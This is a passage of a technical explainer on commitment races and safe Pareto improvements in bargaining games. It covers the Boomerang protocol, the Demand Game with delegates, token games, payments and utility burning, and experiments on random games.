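The Boomerang protocol changes the rules under which agents commit. It requires shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period, during which its maker can withdraw it. An agent that committed later can make its choice to withdraw depend on whether the earlier agent withdraws, but the earlier agent normally cannot make its choice depend on the later agent's.

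Suppose the tentative period is one minute. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob, who hasn't seen this, makes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken, they would be certain to crash. Under Boomerang, they have most of a minute to notice the problem. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice does not", and if Alice keeps her commitment, his lapses and he swerves. Both submit their decisions in a coded form that they can reveal only after the deadline, so neither can use an early announcement to frighten the other.

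Bob is using the same withdrawal clause that caused trouble for the two AIs, but here only the later party can use it, so both know who is supposed to give way.

Another rule lets Bob propose an outcome that is better for both. In the protocol's example, if Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, Alice gains 10 and Bob loses 20 because he drives into a shrubbery. Bob can offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. He lets Alice make her decision depend on whether he confirms the offer. If both carry out the deal, Alice gets 11 and Bob loses only 1.

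But Bob doesn't have to give way. He could go straight unconditionally, hoping Alice will lose her nerve, or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents also still race to be first at the start of the protocol. Getting everyone to use it may be the greatest difficulty, because an agent that can make a binding commitment elsewhere can avoid the tentative period.

### How often do commitments clash?

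In economic models, whether the ability to commit makes conflict worse depends largely on whether commitments can be undone. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) explain that bargaining is typically efficient in models where the parties choose whether to back down and know the penalty for doing so. Commitments then affect who gets what but don't cause a breakdown. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta likewise finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately when conceding is possible but carries a penalty.

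Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, instead model commitments that last until they happen to lapse. Their negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree only when one commitment lapses. With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, while every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. This may be because a majority can go ahead without someone who demands too much.

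Chlaß and Miettinen also tested what people do with the power to commit. Pairs of participants had 12 euros to divide. One proposed a split and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. Responders demanded about half or little more, although self-interested ones would have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the same 2 euros as a rejection.

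When both participants could commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, their demands clustered even more tightly around an equal split. By the later rounds, participants lost almost no money in either version with commitments, but still lost a significant amount without them. The experiment is good evidence that the ability to commit doesn't necessarily make people reckless. However, the stakes were small and an equal split was an obvious choice. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. Kokotajlo's agents may lack these motives or disagree about what they require.

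### Will capable agents solve the problem unaided?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, originally argued that artificial superintelligences would have no reason to rush to commit. It considers agents so far apart that they can interact only by simulating each other. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the other side.

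The essay also proposes a way to limit the damage if two commitments clash. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with a share x, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives x = 47. The agents lose 6 percent of the pie between them, but they avoid a war.

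The second penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk, since it would get 70 if the other asked for only 30 and would still keep 49 if the other asked for 51. But the penalty also makes large clashes wasteful. If two agents each demand 60 percent, each gets 20 percent and the remaining 60 percent of the pie is lost. The method therefore depends on the agents guessing each other's demands fairly accurately.

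The author soon began to doubt the main argument. One worry was that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally form an accurate picture of its opponent, and so become vulnerable to threats. The author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns opponents that commit to an ultimatum without thinking about how others will respond. An agent could decide to yield to these opponents and resist all others. This seems harmless to the agent, because its decision cannot encourage opponents that never considered it. But if agents reason this way, the opponents that commit without thinking win, and the race may begin again. The author still thinks the pie rule might stop a small clash from growing into a disaster.

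The 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* takes a more moderate position. Its author expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Soto explains why greater intelligence may not be enough. A more capable AI will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more for themselves. Cooperation might still improve faster than trickery, but he has seen no convincing argument that it will.

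## How can both sides gain without agreeing on how the conflict would have ended?

Two sides can easily agree to avoid a clash if they expect the same outcome without an agreement. The drivers in Chicken may expect different outcomes. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each can expect a payoff of 2, the average of 3 and 1. But a driver who is 90 percent sure that the other will swerve expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from going straight, so he turns down the coin toss. If both drivers are this confident, they both turn it down and crash.

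An outsider who wants to help has a similar problem. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) imagine that you can either let two friends play Chicken or give each of them $5. The better choice depends on how they would play, and there is no generally accepted way to predict this when a game has several equilibria.

We can sometimes tell that a change would benefit both sides without predicting how the conflict would end. Suppose you could replace every payoff x in Chicken with 2x + 4. A crash would then be worth 4 to each driver instead of 0, and going straight while the other swerves would be worth 10 instead of 3. The drivers would still face the same dilemma, because going straight would still be better exactly when the other driver is more than 50 percent likely to swerve. You would therefore expect them to act as they would have before,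 and both would be better off however they acted.

Usually nobody is there to add to the payoffs, but players can sometimes get a similar benefit from outcomes already available to them. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), the conference paper that introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). They expanded it for a journal in 2022.

### The Demand Game

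The main example again involves Aliceland and Bobbesia, which now both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can raise an army or not, and can either demand the desert or refrain. The rows show Aliceland's choices and the columns show Bobbesia's:

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
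| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a war that is worth −3 to each. (The conference version uses −5, but the argument is the same.) If both demand the desert without armies, only their leaders turn up and there is no war. A country with an army can invade one that has none.

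Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does. Against an armed opponent, it gets at least −3 instead of −5, and against an unarmed one it gets 5 instead of at most 2. Both therefore arm, which leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table. These form a game of Chicken, where demanding is like going straight and refraining is like swerving.

Each parliament leaves this decision to a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and Bob in Bobbesia, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. The commissions are delegates, meaning agents that play a game on a principal's behalf. By default, each parliament tells its delegate to do whatever is best for the country. Even brilliant delegates may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, so war is possible, and the parliaments may have no idea how likely it is.

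Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments give different instructions. Each tells its delegate not to raise an army, and to choose only between demanding and refraining. Each also tells its delegate to treat the outcome in which both demand as if it were war, with a payoff of −3. A parliament could enforce this by paying its delegate according to these numbers. The next table compares the results:

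| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs by default | Delegates' payoffs in the changed game | Countries' payoffs in the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Alice demands, Bob refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

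The parliaments don't have to agree on how likely war was. Each expects to gain 4 times the probability it assigns to war. If Aliceland puts this probability at 1 percent and Bobbesia at 20 percent, Aliceland expects to gain 0.04 and Bobbesia expects to gain 0.8. They can also disagree about who would have backed down.

The method depends on making the delegates dread a harmless clash as if it were war, so that they don't become bolder. If they valued the clash at its true worth of 1, each would always do better to demand, getting 1 instead of 0 if the other demands and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrains. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. But if Alice would have demanded by default and Bob would have refrained, Aliceland would have got 2, so the change would leave it worse off by 1.

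Each parliament must also make its instruction depend on the other's, because a country that disarms alone gets −5. It can submit a program such as "if the other country's instruction matches this one, play the changed game, and otherwise raise an army and demand the desert". If the other country submits the matching program, it never gets less than 0. If it submits anything else, it gets at most 0, by raising an army and not demanding the desert. Neither country can gain by switching to another program, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can achieve any SPI of this kind in a program equilibrium, provided that the default gives each of them at least their minimax payoff.

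### Outcome correspondence

To state the argument precisely, write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the delegates would reach if they played the game Γ. The principals don't know what this outcome is, but they may know something about how it relates to the outcome of another game, Γ′. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of Γ′. The rule is an outcome correspondence from Γ to Γ′ if it is certain that

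Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)).

If the delegates would reach a certain outcome in the first game, then in the second game they would reach one of the outcomes that Φ assigns to it. This may hold for some delegates but not others.

Some outcome correspondences are more informative than others. If Φ assigns every outcome of Γ′ to each outcome of Γ, the claim is always true but useless. If Φ assigns no outcome to some outcome of Γ, the delegates never reach that outcome. A correspondence from a first game to a second can be combined with one from the second to a third to give a correspondence from the first to the third.

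Let uᵢ be principal i's own payoff, as opposed to the payoff that principal i tells the delegate to pursue. A changed game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if it is certain that, for every principal i,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)).

It is a strict SPI if there is also some chance that a principal gains. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI exactly when there is an outcome correspondence from Γ to Γˢ that only ever replaces an outcome with ones at least as good for everybody. To find such a correspondence, the principals usually have to assume something about their delegates. The paper makes two assumptions:

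- Delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically, provided that neither game contains a strictly dominated action.

Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs. Φ now stands for the renaming, and each player i must have constants λᵢ > 0 and cᵢ such that uᵢ(a) = λᵢu′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every outcome a. Chicken is isomorphic to the version in which every payoff x becomes 2x + 4.

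The SPI in the Demand Game follows from these assumptions. By the first, the delegates play the Demand Game as if it contained only the two actions with an army. This smaller game has the same payoffs that the parliaments give their delegates in the changed game, so the two games are isomorphic, with "army, demand" renamed "no army, demand" and "army, refrain" renamed "no army, refrain". By the second assumption, the delegates therefore reach matching outcomes in the two games. Together, these steps give an outcome correspondence from the Demand Game to the changed game. It replaces war with the harmless clash and every other possible outcome with one that has the same payoffs, so the changed game is an SPI, and a strict one if there was any chance of war.

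### Could delegates play the two games differently?

Game theorists often make the first assumption, but it can fail if the delegates have commitment devices of their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is strictly dominated, yet two delegates who could submit programs might both cooperate. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suppose that the delegates can't commit or delegate any further. They can't extend the assumption to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some other action and sometimes worse, because the order in which you remove such actions can affect which game is left.

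The second assumption is easier to doubt, because people respond to the names and history of their options as well as the payoffs. Suppose Bob would yield to an army but would find it humiliating to yield to an unarmed leader. By default, Alice demands and Bob refrains, so Aliceland gets 2. In the changed game, both demand and Aliceland gets 1. The two games are formally isomorphic, but Aliceland has lost by agreeing to the change.

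Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context can matter and suggest including it in the description of the game. The second assumption then either wouldn't apply or would require the context to match too. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the parliaments can't tell from a payoff table alone whether the change is safe. They also have to judge whether their delegates will treat the pretend war as they would have treated a real one.

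If the second assumption fails, the countries still avoid war as long as the delegates obey the order not to raise armies. The countries' payoffs in the changed game always add up to 2, and neither is below 0. But they lose the guarantee that neither country does worse than it would have by default.

A game can also match itself in more than one way. In rock-paper-scissors, renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves the payoffs the same. If delegates had to follow every renaming, a delegate who plays rock would also have to play paper in the same game. The second assumption therefore requires the outcomes to match under only one renaming. The principals don't need to know which one, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games makes no player worse off in any outcome, neither does any other.

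They show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining delegates who consult a book. Each page describes a game without dominated actions and recommends what to do in it, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. A delegate removes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the page with the matching game and follows its advice. Delegates who do this satisfy both assumptions, but they can still go to war because Alice's book may give different advice from Bob's.

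The printer of the book makes any random choices in advance. Suppose instead that Alice decides by tossing a coin. The guarantee then holds only if the coin lands the same way in the changed game as it would have in the original, and nobody can check this because the delegates play only one of them. If the coin could land differently, a country may end up worse off on a particular occasion. Both countries still expect to do at least as well on average, provided that each outcome of the original game is as likely as its match in the changed game.

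### Searching for an improvement

The Demand Game is small enough that you can find the SPI by looking at the table. For games in general, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether their two assumptions yield any SPI beyond leaving the game as it is, even with only two players. It is easy to check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt such a method exists.

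Removing the dominated actions is quick. The hard part is matching each remaining action with an action from the original game so that every outcome turns into one that is at least as good for everybody. The principals can then give the delegates whatever payoffs make the two games isomorphic. In the Demand Game, each country can match its two remaining actions with two of its four original ones in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, which makes 144 combinations for both countries. If each country had 20 actions and 10 remained, each would have about 670 billion ways to match them.

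This result concerns the worst case, so the search may still be quick in a particular game. If the players have m actions between them and l remain after the dominated ones are removed, the search takes time roughly proportional to mˡ at most, which is manageable when l is small. However, real negotiations are seldom laid out as payoff tables, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem gets harder when the game is described more compactly.

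The problem is hard largely because there are so many possible changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper considers a principal who chooses from a finite list of games. If the principal relies on assumptions such as the two above, an efficient method can decide whether one game on the list is a safe improvement on another. Parties who cannot search through every possible instruction may therefore still be able to check a particular proposal, though checking becomes hard again under arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes are related. The search also becomes much easier with token games, in which delegates make symbolic moves that determine what happens in the real game.

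### A guarantee or a better average

Agents can change how they bargain without giving a delegate a different game. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore define an SPI more generally, as a transformation of the agents' strategies. Let p be a list with one strategy for each agent, and let P be the set of all such lists under consideration. A transformation f is an SPI if, for every agent i and every p in P,

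Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p).

In a program game, p is the list of programs that the players would have submitted. In the Demand Game, p describes how the delegates play games in general and which game they must play. The transformation changes the game but not how the delegates play games in general.

The inequality has to hold for each p separately, so a large gain in one case cannot make up for a small loss in another. An improvement in expectation only has to be better on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show the difference with this game:

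| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| Player 1 chooses b | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| Player 1 chooses c | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Action c is strictly dominated by b, so the delegates choose between a and b. Suppose they reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so each principal expects 2. If the principals instead order both delegates to choose c, each gets 3 for certain. Both expect to gain, but the order isn't an SPI, because a principal whose delegate would have won gets 3 instead of 4.

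No SPI can do as well as this order. Both (4, 0) and (0, 4) are efficient, so any change to either would make one of the principals worse off. An SPI therefore can't change those payoffs, and each principal still expects 2. Requiring safety leaves each of them with 1 less on average than the order would.

If both principals know the odds, they have good reason to prefer the order. But a principal who is sure of winning will refuse it, just as the overconfident drivers refuse the coin toss. SPIs are useful when the principals disagree about the odds or cannot estimate them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper relates SPIs to the dominance principle in decision theory, which recommends an option that does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world and better in some. Here, the states are the ways the delegates might play.

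### The justification gap

The guarantee covers only the strategies in P. In the Demand Game, P includes every way of playing that satisfies the two assumptions, but in all of them the parliaments tell their delegates to play the real game as well as they can. DiGiovanni discusses what Oesterheld calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than the default, but agents could also choose something else, so the justification needs to explain why they should compare the SPI only with the default.

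Aliceland could instead order Alice to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens, and make sure that Bob sees the order. If Bobbesia has told Bob to do his best, he will then arm and refrain, since this gives Bobbesia 0 and his other options give it −3 or −5. This follows from the first assumption alone. Aliceland therefore gets 2 for certain, whereas in the changed game it gets 2 only if Alice demands and Bob refrains, and otherwise gets 1 or 0. The ultimatum may therefore be better for Aliceland than the changed game, which is itself better for Aliceland than the default.

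Bobbesia can reason the same way. If both countries issue the ultimatum before seeing the other's, they go to war, as in a commitment race.

The program equilibrium gives Aliceland a reason not to issue the ultimatum, but only if it expects Bobbesia to submit the matching program. That program would respond to the ultimatum by demanding the desert with an army, so Aliceland would get −3. But Aliceland may hope for another program equilibrium, which gives it 2 and Bobbesia 0. This equilibrium exists by the folk theorem, since 0 is Bobbesia's minimax payoff.

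Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar objection for cases where only one player can bind a delegate, and so could simply commit to a favourable action. They reply that the other player may resist unfair treatment out of anger or a sense of fairness, or to build a reputation for standing up to coercion. The prospect of such resistance may well deter Aliceland from issuing an ultimatum. But Aliceland would then be relying on predicting how Bobbesia will react, and SPIs were supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

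DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by finding a transformation that is an SPI for any set of original programs. No default would then have a special status, because the transformation would also apply to the ultimatum. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this with renegotiation programs, which keep each agent's original demand but search for a better outcome if the demands clash. Two countries that would have issued ultimatums could still make the same demands but replace the war with something milder. Whether each country has a reason to submit such a program still depends on what it believes the other will do.

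Oesterheld has also proposed decision factorization, which separates the decision to adopt an SPI from decisions about other commitments. As DiGiovanni reports, Oesterheld thinks an agent should first adopt a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something the principal doesn't value, and only then decide whether to make other commitments. In the Demand Game, the countries would first agree to replace war with the harmless clash, and then decide whether to issue ultimatums. If Aliceland and Bobbesia would make the same decisions about ultimatums with or without the agreement, neither can lose from agreeing. But a country that knows the clash will be harmless may be more willing to issue an ultimatum, and the other country may refuse the agreement for that reason.

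## In which games is such an improvement possible?

The SPI in the Demand Game replaces war with a harmless clash and leaves every other outcome unchanged. No SPI could improve those other outcomes, because they are already efficient. If the payoffs are (2, 0), for example, giving Bobbesia more than 0 would leave Aliceland with less than 2.

Whether another game allows an SPI depends first on the outcomes that might occur by default, which are those left after removing strictly dominated actions. If all of these outcomes are efficient, there is no SPI. This is always the case in games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If some are inefficient, the players have something to gain, but whether they can get it without risk to either depends on what they can commit to.

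### Token games

In the Demand Game, each parliament has to make its delegate dread a harmless clash and convince the other country that it has done so. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that checking a delegate's goals requires a close look at how the delegate makes decisions. This seems impossible when the people with a stake in the result make the decisions themselves.

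They therefore study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. A court can enforce such a promise, and a player who breaks it can lose their reputation. For example, players can promise to settle a dispute with a token game. Each player writes a move on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have committed to a rule that determines what they will do in the real game after each pair of moves. The rule can call for a lottery, run with a public source of random numbers. The players keep their own goals and don't need delegates.

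In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, by making an announcement or sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, so by default both claim only the disputed part. Their payoffs are then (2, 2) if both make announcements, (5, 0) or (0, 5) if only one sends its navy, and (−10, −10) if both do.

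The dominated actions are still useful. If both countries claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. A lottery with two chances in three of (8, −1) and one in three of (−1, 8) is worth (5, 2) on average, which is better than (5, 0). The countries can use lotteries like this to build a token game in which every default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. A clash is then worth −4 to each, which they can arrange by tossing a fair coin between joint control and war. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for the clash, but this doesn't fit its own formula.)

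If the countries play the token game as they would have played the original, in every case at least one expects to gain and neither expects to do worse. However, the new payoffs are averages, so a country that would have got 0 by default now expects 2 but may end up with −1 if it loses the lottery.

### How efficient outcomes limit token games

Players who keep their own goals have fewer SPIs available. The parliaments could replace war and change nothing else because their delegates' payoffs didn't have to match the parliaments' own. In a token game, the players' real payoffs have to give them the same incentives as before. To ensure this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld require the new game to be a rescaled copy of the old one, so each player i's payoff v must become mᵢv + bᵢ, with mᵢ above zero.

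This formula describes a straight line, so two points determine it. If two default outcomes with different payoffs are efficient, each player has two payoffs that must not change, and the only line that preserves both is the one that leaves every payoff unchanged. In the Demand Game, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both efficient, so no token game of this kind is an SPI on it.

If only one default outcome is efficient, the scope for improvement depends on where it ranks among a player's default payoffs. Suppose it gives a player 3, and the player's other default payoffs are 1 and 5. A line that keeps 3 fixed can't raise either of the others without lowering the other one, so the player's payoffs can't change at all. If 3 were the player's highest payoff, the lower ones could all rise towards it.

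Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this reasoning to give a complete test for two-player games that have at least two different default payoff pairs. Here, a payoff pair counts as efficient only if no lottery over the game's outcomes, including those with dominated actions, is a Pareto improvement on it.

- If no default payoff pair is efficient, a token game can provide an SPI.
- If exactly one is efficient, and it gives each player their highest or lowest default payoff, a token game can provide an SPI. If this holds for only one player, the players must also be able to raise that player's payoff slightly, without changing the other's, wherever it differs from the payoff in the efficient pair. If it holds for neither player, there is no SPI.
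- If two or more are efficient, there is no SPI.

A computer can find these SPIs quickly, even with more than two players, by solving a linear program to choose two numbers for each player and check that lotteries can produce the resulting payoffs. But with altered delegates, the search is NP-complete.

If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace each inefficient outcome separately, so an SPI exists whenever any default outcome is inefficient. This would work in the Demand Game, but players can rarely prove what they would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention an exception, a player who is known to be planning to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

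### Chicken with Concede

The test depends on what the players can reach together, so players who can commit to more may find SPIs in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look at three additions to token games: players can destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or make a contract with an outside party. They illustrate payments with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option:

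| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better to swerve than to concede, so nobody concedes by default. But conceding gives the two players a total of 8, while no default outcome gives them more than 6. If player 1 commits to paying some of the 8 to player 2, both can benefit. The players agree to a token game with the moves "dare" and "swerve", in which every default payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

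| Token moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

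When player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 before the payment whether player 1 dares or swerves.

The lottery leaves some risk of a crash after both players dare, so that daring is as risky as it was in the original game. In both the original game and the token game, a player does better to dare only if the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. If player 2 instead conceded after two dares and they shared the 8, the result would be (4, 4). Each player would then always do better to dare, and a player who would have got 5 by default would get 4.

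Another SPI with payments would add 1 to every default payoff, turning (5, 1) into (6, 2). A player who expects to win would prefer this SPI, because the first token game leaves the winner's payoff at 5. A later section discusses the problem of choosing between SPIs.

### Burning utility

If the players can't pay each other, the outcome (1, 5) becomes efficient, because no other outcome gives player 2 as much as 5. This outcome fixes player 1's payoffs, because 1 lies between that player's other default payoffs, but player 2's payoffs can still rise towards 5.

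The difficulty comes when both dare, because the new payoffs must then give player 1 exactly −9 and player 2 more than −9. No lottery can do this, since only a crash gives player 1 as little as −9. Token games that use only lotteries therefore offer no SPI here.

The players can solve this by committing to burn utility, which means giving up something of value for nobody's benefit, such as destroying money. After both dare, they could play the outcome worth (1, 5) and each burn 10, which leaves them with (−9, −5). Applying the same rescaling to player 2's other payoffs gives the best SPI available with burning:

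| Token moves | Default payoffs | With burning | With payments (v becomes 0.5v + 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −9, −5 | −2, −2 |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 | 5, 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 | 4, 4 |

Burning helps because it lets the players improve one payoff without improving the other. In a larger game that Sauerberg and Oesterheld call Hawk-Dove-Crazy, one default outcome is worth (4, 0). An SPI has to raise player 1's payoff there and keep player 2's at 0, but the players can't give player 1 more than 4 without also giving player 2 more than 0. With burning, they can play an outcome worth (5, 5) and have player 2 burn 5, which leaves them with (5, 0). Player 2 gains nothing from this SPI and would be better off breaking the promise to burn, so the promise must be binding.

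In a two-player game, token games with burning can provide an SPI that rescales the original game in exactly two cases. In the first, no default payoff pair is efficient. In the second, exactly one pair is efficient, and it gives the highest default payoff to at least one player whose default payoffs are not all the same. If lotteries alone provide no SPI that benefits both players, adding burning never creates one.

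### Paying each other

With payments, the players can divide a total in any way they like. Only the highest total in the game now limits them, and a default outcome has to stay fixed only if it reaches that total. The theorem for payments covers any number of players. An SPI exists if no default outcome reaches the highest total. If some do, an SPI exists only if there is a player who meets three conditions:

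- The player gets the same payoff in all of the default outcomes that reach the highest total.
- This payoff is the player's highest or lowest default payoff.
- The player has at least one other default payoff.

These conditions can hold even if no action is dominated. If the option to concede is removed and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while player 2 swerves, the payoffs are (−9, −9), (6, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Only (6, 1) reaches the highest total of 7, and 6 is player 1's highest payoff, so player 1's other payoffs can rise. In the best SPI, player 1's payoff v becomes 0.8v + 1.2. For instance, after player 1 swerves and player 2 dares, they play the outcome worth (6, 1) and player 1 pays 4 to player 2, which gives (2, 5) instead of (1, 5).

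Player 2 gets the default payoffs and so has no positive reason to agree. Player 1 can't offer a fee for agreeing, because player 1 would then get less than 6 in the one outcome that has to stay fixed. Players who can make payments also never need to burn payoffs, since burning would only add outcomes with lower total payoffs than any in the original game. But the theorem assumes that players can pay any amount and that the recipient values each payment as much as the payer does, which may not hold between countries that want different things.

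### Selling a bet on the outcome

Payments don't help in the symmetric version of Chicken with payoffs (−9, −9), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Every outcome except the crash reaches the highest total, 6, and each player's payoff varies across those outcomes. Avoiding the crash would raise the players' combined payoff by 24, but they can't keep any of that gain without making it less risky to dare.

They can, however, sell the savings in advance. The players create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both dare in the token game and nothing otherwise. They sell it to an outside bettor and divide the price equally. If both dare in the token game, they swerve in reality, get 3 each, and pay the holder 12 each. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash, plus their share of the price. In every other case, they get their default payoffs plus the same share. Since the share doesn't depend on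 how they play, their incentives don't change.

Suppose the bettor expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium. The chance that both dare is then 1/36, so the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds. If the bettor pays this much and the players play this way, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total in the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in general, the players' expected total equals the game's highest total if the bettor's probabilities are right and the bettor pays the contract's full expected value, provided that value is above zero.

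An SPI of this kind exists in nearly every game. The theorem assumes a bettor who considers every default outcome possible and all others impossible, and who will pay something for any contract with a positive expected value. The method then fails only if all default outcomes have the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher one. The bettor may lose the whole price of the contract.

The sale must not affect how the players behave, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three further assumptions. The players make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making a crash more likely. They don't see the price until they have played, because they could learn from it how likely the bettor thinks a crash is. Finally, the bettor can't influence the game. This last assumption looks hard to satisfy in a real conflict, because a bettor who gets paid if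 there is a clash has a reason to provoke one.

Two separate groups of players can swap contracts instead of finding a buyer. Each group receives what the other pays out after a clash, so nobody has to estimate probabilities.

### How often do random games allow an SPI?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they repeatedly removed strictly dominated actions, then checked whether each method could provide an SPI. They then looked for the SPI that increased the players' total payoff the most, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely.

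They also included a simple baseline, in which the players agree on a single lottery that is at least as good for both as every default outcome. The average gains in the table include games with no SPI, which count as zero:

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreed lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single agreed lottery with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
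| Delegates with altered goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Delegates with altered goals and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments provide an SPI far more often than the other methods, but in 71 percent of the games where they do, only one player can gain. A player with nothing to gain may still agree, but could just as well refuse. Token games with payments let both players gain in 13.3 percent of all games, not much more often than altered delegates with payments.

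The results also depend on which actions you assume the players will avoid. The main experiment removed an action only if a single other action was always better. If you also remove actions that are always worse than some lottery over other actions, token games with payments provide an SPI in 51.6 percent of games, and token games with burning in 16.4 percent. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one gave similar results.

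These percentages don't measure how many real conflicts allow an SPI, because real payoffs follow patterns, such as war being bad for both sides, that independent random numbers don't reproduce. Two outcomes almost never have exactly the same total payoff when payoffs are random, but they often do in disputes over how to divide something. In the Costly War game, the two sides' payoffs add up to 100 for every peaceful division of the territory. If more than one division might occur by default, payments can't provide an SPI, although an outside bettor could. The experiments may therefore make payments look more useful than they would be in such disputes.

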